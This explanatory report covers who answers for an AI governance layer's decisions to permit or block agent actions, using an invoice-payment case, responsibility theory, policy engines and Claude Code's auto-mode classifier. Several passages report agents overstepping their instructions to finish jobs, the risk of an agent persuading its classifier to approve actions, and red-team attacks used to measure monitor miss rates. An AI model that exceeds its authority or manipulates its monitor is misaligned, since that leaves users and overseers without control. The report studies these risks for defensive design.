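# Who answers when a governance layer blocks or permits an AI agent's action in a company

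## What a governance layer does and what it means to answer for its decisions

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions in other systems. Companies use agents for work such as paying invoices, updating customer records and running commands on servers. For each action, the agent issues a tool call, which is a single request to another system, such as to send a payment. A governance layer is the set of controls between that request and its execution. The layer permits the call, blocks it, or escalates it, which means the action waits until a person decides. The rules, thresholds and criteria it applies are its policy.

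Earlier safeguards, usually called guardrails, filter the text going into and out of a chatbot. They cannot check whether a payment is going to the right account. *From Guardrails to Governance* (Parwani, 2026) describes a governance layer as a check on which tools an agent may reach, which operations it may perform with them, what values it may enter and what conditions must hold when the action runs. Parwani heads product in AI security and has a commercial interest in the conclusion that firms need such a layer, but governments also worry about the risks of agents. Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), and the announcement by CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies among them, lists "accountability gaps" among those risks.

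### One payment, from instruction to effect

A hypothetical manufacturer buys an agent to pay its suppliers. Under the company's policy, the agent automatically pays approved suppliers up to €50,000. Larger payments are referred to an approver, the person who decides on escalated actions. Any payment waits for a person if the supplier's bank details have changed.

A clerk tells the agent to pay the week's invoices. The agent reads a €9,000 invoice from a bearings maker, matches it to a purchase order and prepares a tool call giving the bank's payment service the payee, account number and amount. The layer intercepts the call before it reaches the bank. The supplier is on the approved list, the amount is under the limit and the bank details match those on file, so the layer releases the call and the bank pays. If the invoice had been for €70,000, the layer would have held the call for the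 approver. If the layer had blocked the call outright, an authorized person could still have allowed it, which is called an override.

The layer records each decision in a decision log, along with the inputs, the policy version and the outcome. That log is one part of the audit trail, the linked records that run from the clerk's instruction to the movement of money. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual chain as user, agent, skill (a packaged ability the agent can load), tool and service, sometimes with a human approval in between. Somebody built, bought or set up each link in that chain.

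| Party | What it does | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Supplies the AI model | The company whose model reads the invoices |
| Agent vendor | Builds the agent around the model | The seller of the payment agent |
| Governance-software vendor | Supplies the software that intercepts tool calls | The maker of the control in front of the bank |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work in its own business | The manufacturer |
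| Agent owner | Answers, by name, for the agent's purpose, permissions and conduct | The head of accounts payable |
| Policy author | Writes the rules and thresholds | The person who chose €50,000 |
| Approver | Decides on escalated actions | A finance manager |
| Affected outsider | Feels the effects without a say in the set-up | A supplier waiting for its money |

One company or person can fill several of these roles. A vendor may sell the model, the agent and the control as a single product, and the head of accounts payable may also have written the policy. The agent owner is the role firms most easily leave empty. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) feared agents that keep setting themselves tasks with no clear human owner to switch them off, and said deployers find it hard to oversee every agent they run. Singapore's model framework for agents addresses this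 in some set-ups by tying the agent to a human user or department that authorises what it does, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

### Four outcomes and two mistakes

Both permits and blocks can be right or wrong. Letting the €9,000 for bearings through is a right permit, and stopping a forged invoice is a right block. A wrong permit, or false negative, lets through an action that the layer should have stopped, while a wrong block, or false positive, stops one that it should have let through. A layer can apply its settings correctly and still permit a payment to a thief, so what it "should" do can't be defined only by its settings.

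Case A is a wrong permit of that kind. A fraudster submits an invoice for €48,000 in the name of an approved supplier, but with the fraudster's own account number. The rule about changed bank details is meant to stop this kind of fraud, but the check behind it compares only the supplier's name with the name on file. Because the names match and the sum is €2,000 under the limit, the payment goes through without human review.

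Case B is a wrong block. The layer holds a genuine payment of €12,000 over a weekend. The unpaid supplier stops delivering, and the lost production costs the manufacturer €90,000. A hold has the same effect as a block while nobody is there to decide, even though the layer has not strictly refused the payment.

Most firms would investigate case A rather than case B, even though case B costs nearly twice as much. A wrong permit leaves evidence, such as money missing from an account, a crime to report, or a real supplier asking where its payment is. A wrong block is harder to notice because its log entry can look just like the entry for a block that stopped a fraud, with the same rule and the same outcome. To tell the two apart, somebody has to work out what would have happened if the payment had gone through. The loss turns up later and elsewhere, in case B as a shortfall in the factory's output.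 Most wrong blocks are also small, and a clerk resolves them by paying the invoice by hand. These comparisons are inferred from how each mistake comes to light, not from measured rates, and case B is untypical because it is large enough for someone to trace.

Designers sometimes deliberately make a system more prone to false alarms. The philosopher Andreas Matthias's 2004 article *The responsibility gap* describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer whose makers took great care that it should not miss a cancer and much less care to avoid alarming healthy people. Matthias thinks they chose correctly because a missed cancer is the more dangerous error, though he grants that a false diagnosis can do serious financial and emotional harm. With payments, whether a wrong block is less harmful than a wrong approval depends on the payment, since a factory may be relying on a €12,000 invoice being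 paid.

False alarms can also lead people to miss real dangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Most of its cryptic error messages had nothing to do with patient safety, and one operator had grown so used to them that she tended to ignore them. She failed to notice when the machine was set to give an overdose.

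### Causing, answering and paying

Many people and firms helped cause the loss in case A: the fraudster, the clerk who gave the instruction, the firms that built the agent, whoever wrote the name comparison, and whoever approved it. Having helped cause the loss does little to settle who should answer for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a scientist who stumbles when a fly gets in her eye, breaks a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few would blame her as they would if she had dropped the tube deliberately. If keeping the laboratory safe is part of her job, she is also responsible in another sense, and she has that duty whether or not anything breaks. Such duties also affect which causes people single out. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that an oil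 executive who neglected a duty may rank among the most important causes of a disaster even if the workers on the rig contributed more to it.

Accountability is the duty of an identified party to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. Liability is a narrower, legal obligation to compensate for harm or pay a penalty. The law has its own ways of dividing liability between vendor and deployer. The accountable party and the liable party can be different. The head of accounts payable may have to explain case A to the finance director, and may lose a promotion over it, without owing anyone money. The manufacturer may have to pay the genuine supplier even if nobody on its staff was careless.

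The idea of someone entitled to ask comes from political science. Bovens, writing about the institutions of the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), wanted a definition precise enough to test. His shortest definition of accountability is "the obligation to explain and justify conduct". In full, it is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must give the forum an account of what it did and why, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Another body can impose those consequences, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves parliament to act, which often happens. Consequences don't have to follow in every case, but for Bovens they must be possible, or the actor is only providing information.

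By that definition, some familiar claims about governance layers seem incomplete. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, meaning that it keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct what happened. Auditability is necessary, but if nobody has the standing to ask about the log, even a perfect one provides only transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability and not a substitute for it. The ministry's announcement of the Singapore framework, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes making people "meaningfully accountable" by defining checkpoints where a human must approve. A checkpoint supplies a possible actor but no forum for that person to answer to. Approval also happens before the event, whereas Bovens's account-giving comes afterwards.

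*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes four questions from Bovens: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The first is mostly what makes Case A difficult, while the difficulty in Case B is the third. The finance director and the head of production can both demand an explanation of the hold, but the unpaid supplier may have no way to see the log and nobody obliged to respond to it. *The accountability gap in autonomous AI* (Slocum, 2026), an IBM article that also promotes IBM's products, lists questions that auditors, regulators, boards or clients might ask a firm, including who authorised the transaction from end to end, which people own the process, and whether the agent did only what its configuration allowed.

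### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Each of the eight parties in the table can point to another. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson described this difficulty among government officials as the problem of many hands. When many people contribute in many ways to a decision, it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. As Cooper and colleagues retell her argument, firms build software without any one person in charge of every decision, separate teams write its parts, the finished system relies on other systems, and the hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning adds models that one company trains and many others reuse. Thompson rejects the most common excuse, that someone else would have done the same, because if it clears one person it clears everyone. He also proposes asking who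 designed the process, or who left it unrepaired despite having the knowledge and power to change it. In case A, the answer is whoever let a comparison of names substitute for a check of bank details, rather than the clerk.

The responsibility gap is a more radical worry than many hands, because it leaves nobody responsible at all, rather than several people whose shares nobody can sort out. Matthias starts with ordinary machines, where the operator answers for what the machine does as long as it behaves as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning in use, because neither of them can predict what it will do. In his example, which resembles case B, a lift that learns from traffic in the building strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. Society must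 then either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept harms for which it can't justly blame anyone. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates the argument for today's agents, which no user, developer or deployer fully controls.

The main reply is that people can be responsible for a harm without having control at the moment it happens. The Cambridge chapter compares the user of an autonomous system to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer during the seizure, but knew the risk and chose to drive. In the same way, someone at the manufacturer chose to deploy the agent, someone gave it permission to reach the bank and someone wrote the policy. They could not have known which invoice would be forged, but they knew that forged bank details were a danger because they had a rule about them. The reply is weaker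 where nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm, and the chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain there. It still holds where people could have foreseen the harm but didn't think about it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) raises but does not settle the question of whether an owner who never configured access controls is responsible for what follows. By Thompson's standard, ignorance excuses the owner only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and the owner is responsible if a competent person should have expected mistakes of that sort.

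Matthias also contrasts neural networks, whose contents nobody can read, with systems of explicit rules, which people can inspect and correct at any time. A €50,000 limit and a comparison of two names are both explicit rules. His argument therefore applies much more to the model inside the agent than to a layer made of written rules, except where the layer itself relies on a trained model.

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue the opposite in *The Accountability Horizon*, using a mathematical proof. They set four requirements for any scheme that assigns responsibility to individual parties: no party bears responsibility without having contributed causally, no party bears responsibility beyond what it could foresee, at least one party bears a real share for every type of outcome, and the shares add up to the whole. Within their model, no scheme can meet all four once the agents' autonomy passes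 a certain threshold and people and agents influence one another in a loop. More oversight or auditing does not help while autonomy stays above the threshold. Below it, workable schemes exist.

An approver who answers an agent's requests and shapes its next attempt may already form such a loop, so the open question for a firm is how autonomous the agent is. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure autonomy partly by how often an agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. A layer that confines the agent to payments the manufacturer would approve lowers that rate, so the theorem supports a tight policy at least as much as it counts against naming an owner. Even above the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga still point to shared forms of responsibility, such as the legal doctrine that lets a court hold several defendants liable together for a harm it cannot divide among them.

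## How the layer decides: rules, classifiers and escalation

A governance layer can decide using a rule engine or a classifier. A rule engine compares facts about a tool call with conditions that somebody wrote, and the same facts always produce the same answer. A classifier is a trained model that reads the call and estimates whether the user authorised it. Matthias's contrast between explicit rules and neural networks applies here too, since an investigator can trace a rule engine's mistake to a person more easily than a classifier's.

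### From tool call to decision

In April 2026 Microsoft released a free rule engine for agents. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the engine intercepts every action before execution. It accepts policies in YAML, a plain text format for settings, and in Rego and Cedar, two languages for access rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a counterpart called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, customers write their rules in Cedar or in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar.

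The layer has to intercept a call before it can check it. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, lists four common places to do so: inside the agent's own code, in a gateway in front of its tools, in a proxy on its network connection, and in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. The choice limits which rules can work. A network proxy has the destination of a request but no definition of the tool behind it, while a wrapper in the agent's code has every argument but no network destination. Shaw, who built the product under test, Oathpost, found that its four interception points led to identical decisions wherever they could carry the same call, except that one of them did not query the decision service for a few unusual inputs.

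The layer then assembles facts about the call. In Shaw's system these include the caller's role and identity, the tool, its arguments, the destination and counts of recent calls. AWS also lets a rule depend on the time of day or on earlier events in the same session. The engine has only the facts somebody's code passes to it. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine*, the ready-made connector to Microsoft's agent framework passes the policy check the agent's name, the message, the time and little else. The manufacturer from the earlier example would have to add the invoice amount and the supplier's bank details itself.

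With the facts in hand, the engine evaluates the policy. A simplified policy for the payment agent, in the format of Microsoft's toolkit, could look like this:

```
rules:
  - name: bank-details-changed
    condition: {field: payee_matches_file, operator: eq, value: false}
    action: deny
    priority: 100
  - name: over-limit
    condition: {field: amount_eur, operator: gt, value: 50000}
    action: deny
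    priority: 90
  - name: approved-supplier
    condition: {field: supplier_approved, operator: eq, value: true}
    action: allow
    priority: 50
defaults:
  action: deny
```

The engine checks the rules from highest to lowest priority and applies the first one that matches. The genuine €9,000 invoice for bearings matches neither of the first two rules but matches the third, which allows the payment. An invoice for €70,000 matches `over-limit`. A payment to an unknown supplier matches no rule, so the engine applies the default.

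Case A's forged invoice for €48,000 also gets through because of a mistake in the name comparison, the code that fills in `payee_matches_file`. Nothing in the policy looks wrong, so an investigator has to ask who wrote that code as well as who wrote the policy.

Finally, the engine returns its decision. Microsoft's engine reports whether it allowed the call, which rule matched and why, and adds an entry for the audit trail. Its rules can allow, deny, block, or allow with a log entry, but they can't escalate; human approval is a separate on-or-off setting. According to AWS, AgentCore policies can only permit or forbid. Oathpost has a third outcome, approval required. With Microsoft's engine or AgentCore, the manufacturer has to set up separately the step that sends a €70,000 payment to the finance manager. If nobody does, a payment that the written policy says to "refer to an approver" is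 simply refused.

### Defaults, conflicts and failures

No set of rules covers every call, so somebody has to choose what happens to the calls that no rule covers. AgentCore uses default deny, which means that it allows a request only when a permit policy applies and no forbid policy overrides it. An engine with no policies therefore denies everything. Microsoft's toolkit lets the deployer choose, and its sample policies deny by default in live systems and allow by default in development. Elsewhere in the same toolkit, an empty list of approved tools lets the agent use all of them, so an omission there can allow payments that a similar omission in AgentCore would block.

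Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose the manufacturer's head office forbids payments to new suppliers, with priority 100, and a local manager adds an exception for the payment agent, with priority 50. Microsoft offers four ways to settle this:

| Method | Payment to a new supplier |
|---|---|
| Any denial wins | Stopped |
| Any permission wins | Released |
| Highest priority wins (the default) | Stopped |
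| Most specific rule wins | Released |

The outcome depends on a setting that neither the head office nor the local manager may have looked at. AWS gives its customers no such choice, because a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. This makes an emergency stop simple. In an AWS example, a single forbid rule with no conditions disables every tool. According to AWS, the service also analyses each new rule together with all existing ones before the new rule takes effect, and the customer decides whether any problems found should block it.

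The layer may fail, for example because its database has crashed. If it fails closed, the agent's software refuses the call. If it fails open, the call runs unchecked. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes this as a setting for each role in Oathpost. The manual recommends failing closed wherever the firm enforces its rules, but by default the product fails open with an alert. Overload can also trigger the setting, because each Oathpost worker accepts only 64 requests at a time and the agent's software treats a rejected request as an outage. On a busy day at the end of the month, the default could therefore let payments through unchecked. The software appears to apply the setting reliably. In 17,810 test calls during three kinds of induced failure, Shaw found no case in which it departed from the setting.

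Oathpost also has an observe mode, in which the engine records the calls it would have denied but lets them run. Firms use it to test a policy without disrupting work. If a firm forgets to switch to enforcement, the layer blocks nothing, even though its log lists refusals.

### Turning a written policy into rules

Companies write policies in ordinary language, and someone has to turn them into conditions a machine can check. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes breaking each requirement into seven parts: who acts, the type of action, what it affects, under what condition, what the layer decides, what evidence it leaves, and who owns the rule. For "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders", the actor is a purchasing agent, the action is creating an order, the condition is that the vendor is on a list, and the procurement department owns the rule.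 Naming an owner for every rule means that firms decide who answers for it in advance, instead of asking only after a loss.

Koch then asks whether a machine can apply the requirement before the action happens. The machine must be able to observe the relevant facts in time, and the rule must be precise and take little ethical or social judgement to apply. Enforcing a rule in advance is also more worthwhile when mistakes are hard to undo. In Koch's invented purchasing case, the vendor list passes easily, and so does a requirement for human approval above €5,000. The requirement that supplier rankings remain "fair, explainable, and contestable" fails, and Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review. Koch has not tested the proposed method in a working company, but the distinction is sound. If the manufacturer's policy is to pay suppliers within a "reasonable"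 time, it fails for the same reason as "fair". Somebody has to choose a limit, such as 30 or 60 days, and the person who enters that number is making company policy.

Even an exact requirement can change when it is translated into a rule. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the written requirement limits refunds to $500 or less, but the rule permits only amounts below $500. The engine would therefore block a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. A customer who copies the rule will probably answer for that error.

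Many written rules never become machine rules. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied 481 public files in which developers write instructions for Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules Yan's method found had a matching built-in control, depending on how close a match Yan required, and the method missed about a third of the eligible rules. "Never run npm publish" has a matching control because the software can recognise that command, but "Never put customer secrets in logs" doesn't, because somebody or something must judge what counts as a secret. Developers could enforce more of the rules by writing extra code. Both kinds of rule look the same in the file, and the developer gets no sign of which ones the software will enforce.

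Language models can now do some of the translating. AWS offers to convert an English sentence into Cedar, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which one component drafts Cedar rules from a firm's documents and others criticise the drafts until they reach a set standard. The format of the rules can itself lose information. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) points out that a flat list of permissions has no place for a condition such as "after registration closes", the difference between "must" and "should", or the sentence a rule came from. Without the source sentence, nobody can easily trace a bad rule back to the person who wrote the original policy.

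Checking a translation means checking what *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls coverage and faithfulness. Every requirement needs a rule, and every rule needs a requirement that justifies it. To check faithfulness, a model that has not seen the original sentence describes the finished rule in English, and the system compares that description with the original. This catches some errors, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that nobody can directly verify full agreement, because the original sentences are ambiguous. In case A, the manufacturer had a requirement about changed bank details and a rule for it, so a coverage check would have found nothing missing. A faithfulness check would have caught the mistake only if it included the code that compares the names.

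### A classifier in place of a rule: Claude Code's auto mode

Deciding whether a user has authorised an action often takes interpretation, and classifiers are meant for such questions. Claude Code, which writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer, used to ask the developer before running most commands. Auto mode, launched on 24 March 2026, hands most of those approvals to a classifier (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

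Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for a tool call. Actions that only read or search go ahead without a check, as do actions that match certain permission rules set by the user. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because developers can review them afterwards. Everything else, including commands and web requests, goes to a classifier.

The classifier works from a long set of written instructions. Anthropic fixes most of them for all customers, including how to work out what a command really does, how to read the user's wishes, and in what order to apply the tests. The customer can fill in three slots. One lists the websites, storage and internal services that count as trusted, another lists what to block, and the third lists exceptions. Anthropic supplies defaults for all three, including more than twenty block rules. The instructions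 set a strict standard for consent. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

The check has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the call, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer determines whether the call is blocked. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on those it flags.

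At both stages the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because they may contain hostile text. This leaves the classifier with less context. If the agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the classifier may be unable to tell whether that job belongs to the user.

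When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code stops and escalates to a person. If no person is connected, the program ends. Claude Code escalates based on how often the classifier has blocked the agent, whereas the manufacturer's policy escalates based on the size of a payment.

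Claude Code's auto mode fails closed, meaning that it blocks an action when the classifier returns no verdict. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) incidentally shows how this can increase wrong blocks. In one test, recorded requests were sent to a stronger model instead of the usual classifier, and it refused to answer any of the 197 that reached the second stage. Wrong permits fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 authorised actions. Because the refusals counted as blocks, the drop in wrong permits is not evidence that the stronger model had better judgement.

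### Why the measured error rates differ so much

Anthropic measured wrong blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. To measure wrong permits, it collected 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, mostly to finish the job. The first stage missed 6.6% of them, and both stages together missed 17%, or about nine. Because there were so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure runs from roughly 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company, the full system missed 5.7%.

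In most of the 17% that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. The user had asked for something related, or had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans, after a trial in which it caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Its classifier also got better at catching deliberate attacks. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a safety firm, to insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether the destination of some code was public or private, the share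 of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had kept from Anthropic, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. The 7% also can't replace the 17% figure, which came from eager agents rather than attackers.

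An independent test found far higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to tidy up computer systems, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files. They made the requests deliberately vague and placed forbidden targets beside permitted ones. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond what was permitted (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate ones (19.8%).

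Part of the 81.0% comes from actions the classifier never checked. Ninety-three of the actions were edits inside the project folder, and 51 of those were excessive. Anthropic's engineers designed auto mode to permit such edits without a check, so a better classifier would not change the result for them. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it wrongly permitted 70.3% of the excessive ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

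The definition of "too far" matters even more. Ji and colleagues regard their answer key as a mechanical reading of each request. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues reused the 128 requests with newer versions of Claude Code and two competing agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three agents permitted 54–93% of the excessive actions. But 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule to delete only the user's own files. When Yang and colleagues added those rules to the requests, wrong permits for the same recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and wrong blocks also fell.

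Yang and colleagues have the stronger case, because no checker can apply a limit that nobody has given it. But they took their added rules from the answer key, and a real user would rarely state the limits so completely. If the user or the deployer never stated the limit, much of the fault for a wrong permit lies with whoever should have stated it, and buying a stronger model won't fix the problem.

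| Test of auto mode | Wrong blocks | Wrong permits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 real calls by staff | 0.4% | not measured |
| Anthropic: 52 real actions by overeager agents | not measured | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial data leaks | not measured | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: Apollo's artificial attacks, after the August changes | not measured | 7% |
| Ji and colleagues: 253 actions on vague requests | 19.8% | 81.0% |
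| Ji and colleagues: the 160 actions the classifier checked | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| Yang and colleagues: the same requests, newer version | 37% | 54% |

The rates differ mainly because the tests involved decisions of different difficulty. Most of the staff's 10,000 calls were routine and easy to permit. A command that sends passwords to a stranger is fairly easy to recognise. Choosing between two nearly identical files, one of them a colleague's, is hard without knowing who owns each one. A deployer should consider which of these situations its own agents will meet. For the manufacturer, telling a forged invoice from a genuine one that looks much like it is closer to choosing between the two files than to permitting a routine call.

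Repeating a test can also change its result. When Yang and colleagues ran the same 24 excessive actions through Claude Code's usual classifier three times, it permitted 13, 10 and 16 of them. An investigator who reruns a disputed decision may therefore get a different result, which would not happen with the manufacturer's €50,000 rule.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

A wrong-block rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but its effect depends on how rare bad actions are. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls and 20 of them exceed its authority. Of the 9,980 legitimate calls, a layer with Anthropic's published rates blocks 0.4%, or about 40. Of the 20 excessive ones it misses 17%, which leaves about 3 wrong permits and 17 right blocks. The layer has blocked 57 calls in all, and 40 of them were legitimate:

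40 ÷ (40 + 17) ≈ 70%

About seven in ten blocks are wrong, even though the layer handles more than 99% of all calls correctly. This is an illustration, not a measurement of Claude Code, because the two rates come from different datasets and the figure of 20 excessive calls in 10,000 is an assumption. With 100 excessive calls, only about a third of the blocks would be wrong. With about 48 excessive calls, right and wrong blocks would be equally common.

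By the same arithmetic, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 848 calls and miss only one of the 20 excessive ones. Adding the second stage removes about 800 of the wrong blocks but lets through about two more excessive calls. Anthropic's choice is easy to defend for a coding agent, which can usually try another way. A firm whose agent moves money might accept more wrong blocks to catch more excessive calls, but the instructions that set this balance are in the fixed part of the template, so the firm can adjust it only indirectly, through the three slots.

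### Who sets what

The table divides these choices among the vendor, the deployer and the user (the person instructing the agent, such as the manufacturer's clerk). A dash means the party has no direct part in the choice.

| Element | Vendor | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the layer intercepts calls | Offers one or more places | Chooses among them and connects its agents | – |
| Facts available to the rules | Supplies a basic set | Adds business data, such as bank details | – |
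| Rules and thresholds | Supplies examples | Writes them | – |
| Result when no rule applies | AWS fixes it at deny | Chooses, in Microsoft's toolkit | – |
| Result when rules conflict | AWS fixes it at forbid; Microsoft sets a default | Can pick another method in Microsoft's toolkit | – |
| Result when the layer fails | Oathpost arrives set to fail open; Claude Code blocks | Can set Oathpost to fail closed | – |
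| Observing or enforcing | Offers both modes in Oathpost | Chooses for each role | – |
| Classifier's fixed instructions | Anthropic writes them | – | – |
| Classifier's three slots | Anthropic supplies defaults | Can add prohibitions that no user's request can lift | Can adjust them in settings |
| Blocks before a person steps in | Anthropic sets 3 in a row or 20 in total | – | – |
| Whether auto mode is on | Anthropic makes it the starting mode | Can set another default or disable it | Can switch modes unless the deployer has disabled auto mode |
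| Limits of a particular task | – | Can write standing limits | States them in the request, or leaves them out |

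## When a person signs off: what human approval adds

Under the manufacturer's policy, a finance manager must approve payments above €50,000. Firms add human approvers partly because some cases need judgement that nobody has managed to write into a rule, such as deciding whether an unusual invoice fits what the factory ordered last month. They also want the record to name someone the finance director can question after a loss.

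Companies that let software approve most of an agent's actions still have people check certain ones. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's own blog, draws on interviews with three of the company's customers. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer had built a tool that let a small model approve routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. A manager at Garner Health set Claude Code not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, still checks every call by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure.

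### Anthropic's test with 1,053 reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a controlled test of how well people review an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

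People caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People's catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Willison points out that the classifier would still have let 11% through.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

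| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Placing a person behind the classifier would have added little here, because people caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, about 5%. An approver who saw only a few prompts a day might do better, but Anthropic did not test that.

Anthropic's figures from ordinary use are weaker evidence. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. But if nearly all the commands are harmless, a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The same users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans. This suggests that developers do read what they have an opinion about, though they may reject plans for being clumsy rather than dangerous. Users turning off permission prompts is a clearer sign of fatigue.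 A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The 1,053 testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that was not theirs, so a bad command would not have harmed them. Someone protecting their own company's database might read commands more carefully. The test covered one coding tool, and the company running it was about to make the classifier the default. The comparison also covers only one kind of mistake, since Anthropic gives no figures for harmless commands that the testers or the classifier stopped.

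Anthropic also examined real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

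These limits probably don't reverse the result for commands of this kind, because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide, but they are a good reason not to apply the 13.6% figure to invoices.

### What independent studies found

Researchers outside the AI companies have found the same weakness, although with higher catch rates. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. An approver's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the check worked.

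Time and skill made more difference. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure made participants more attentive, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, but they give little support to the idea that an occasional alarm keeps approvers alert.

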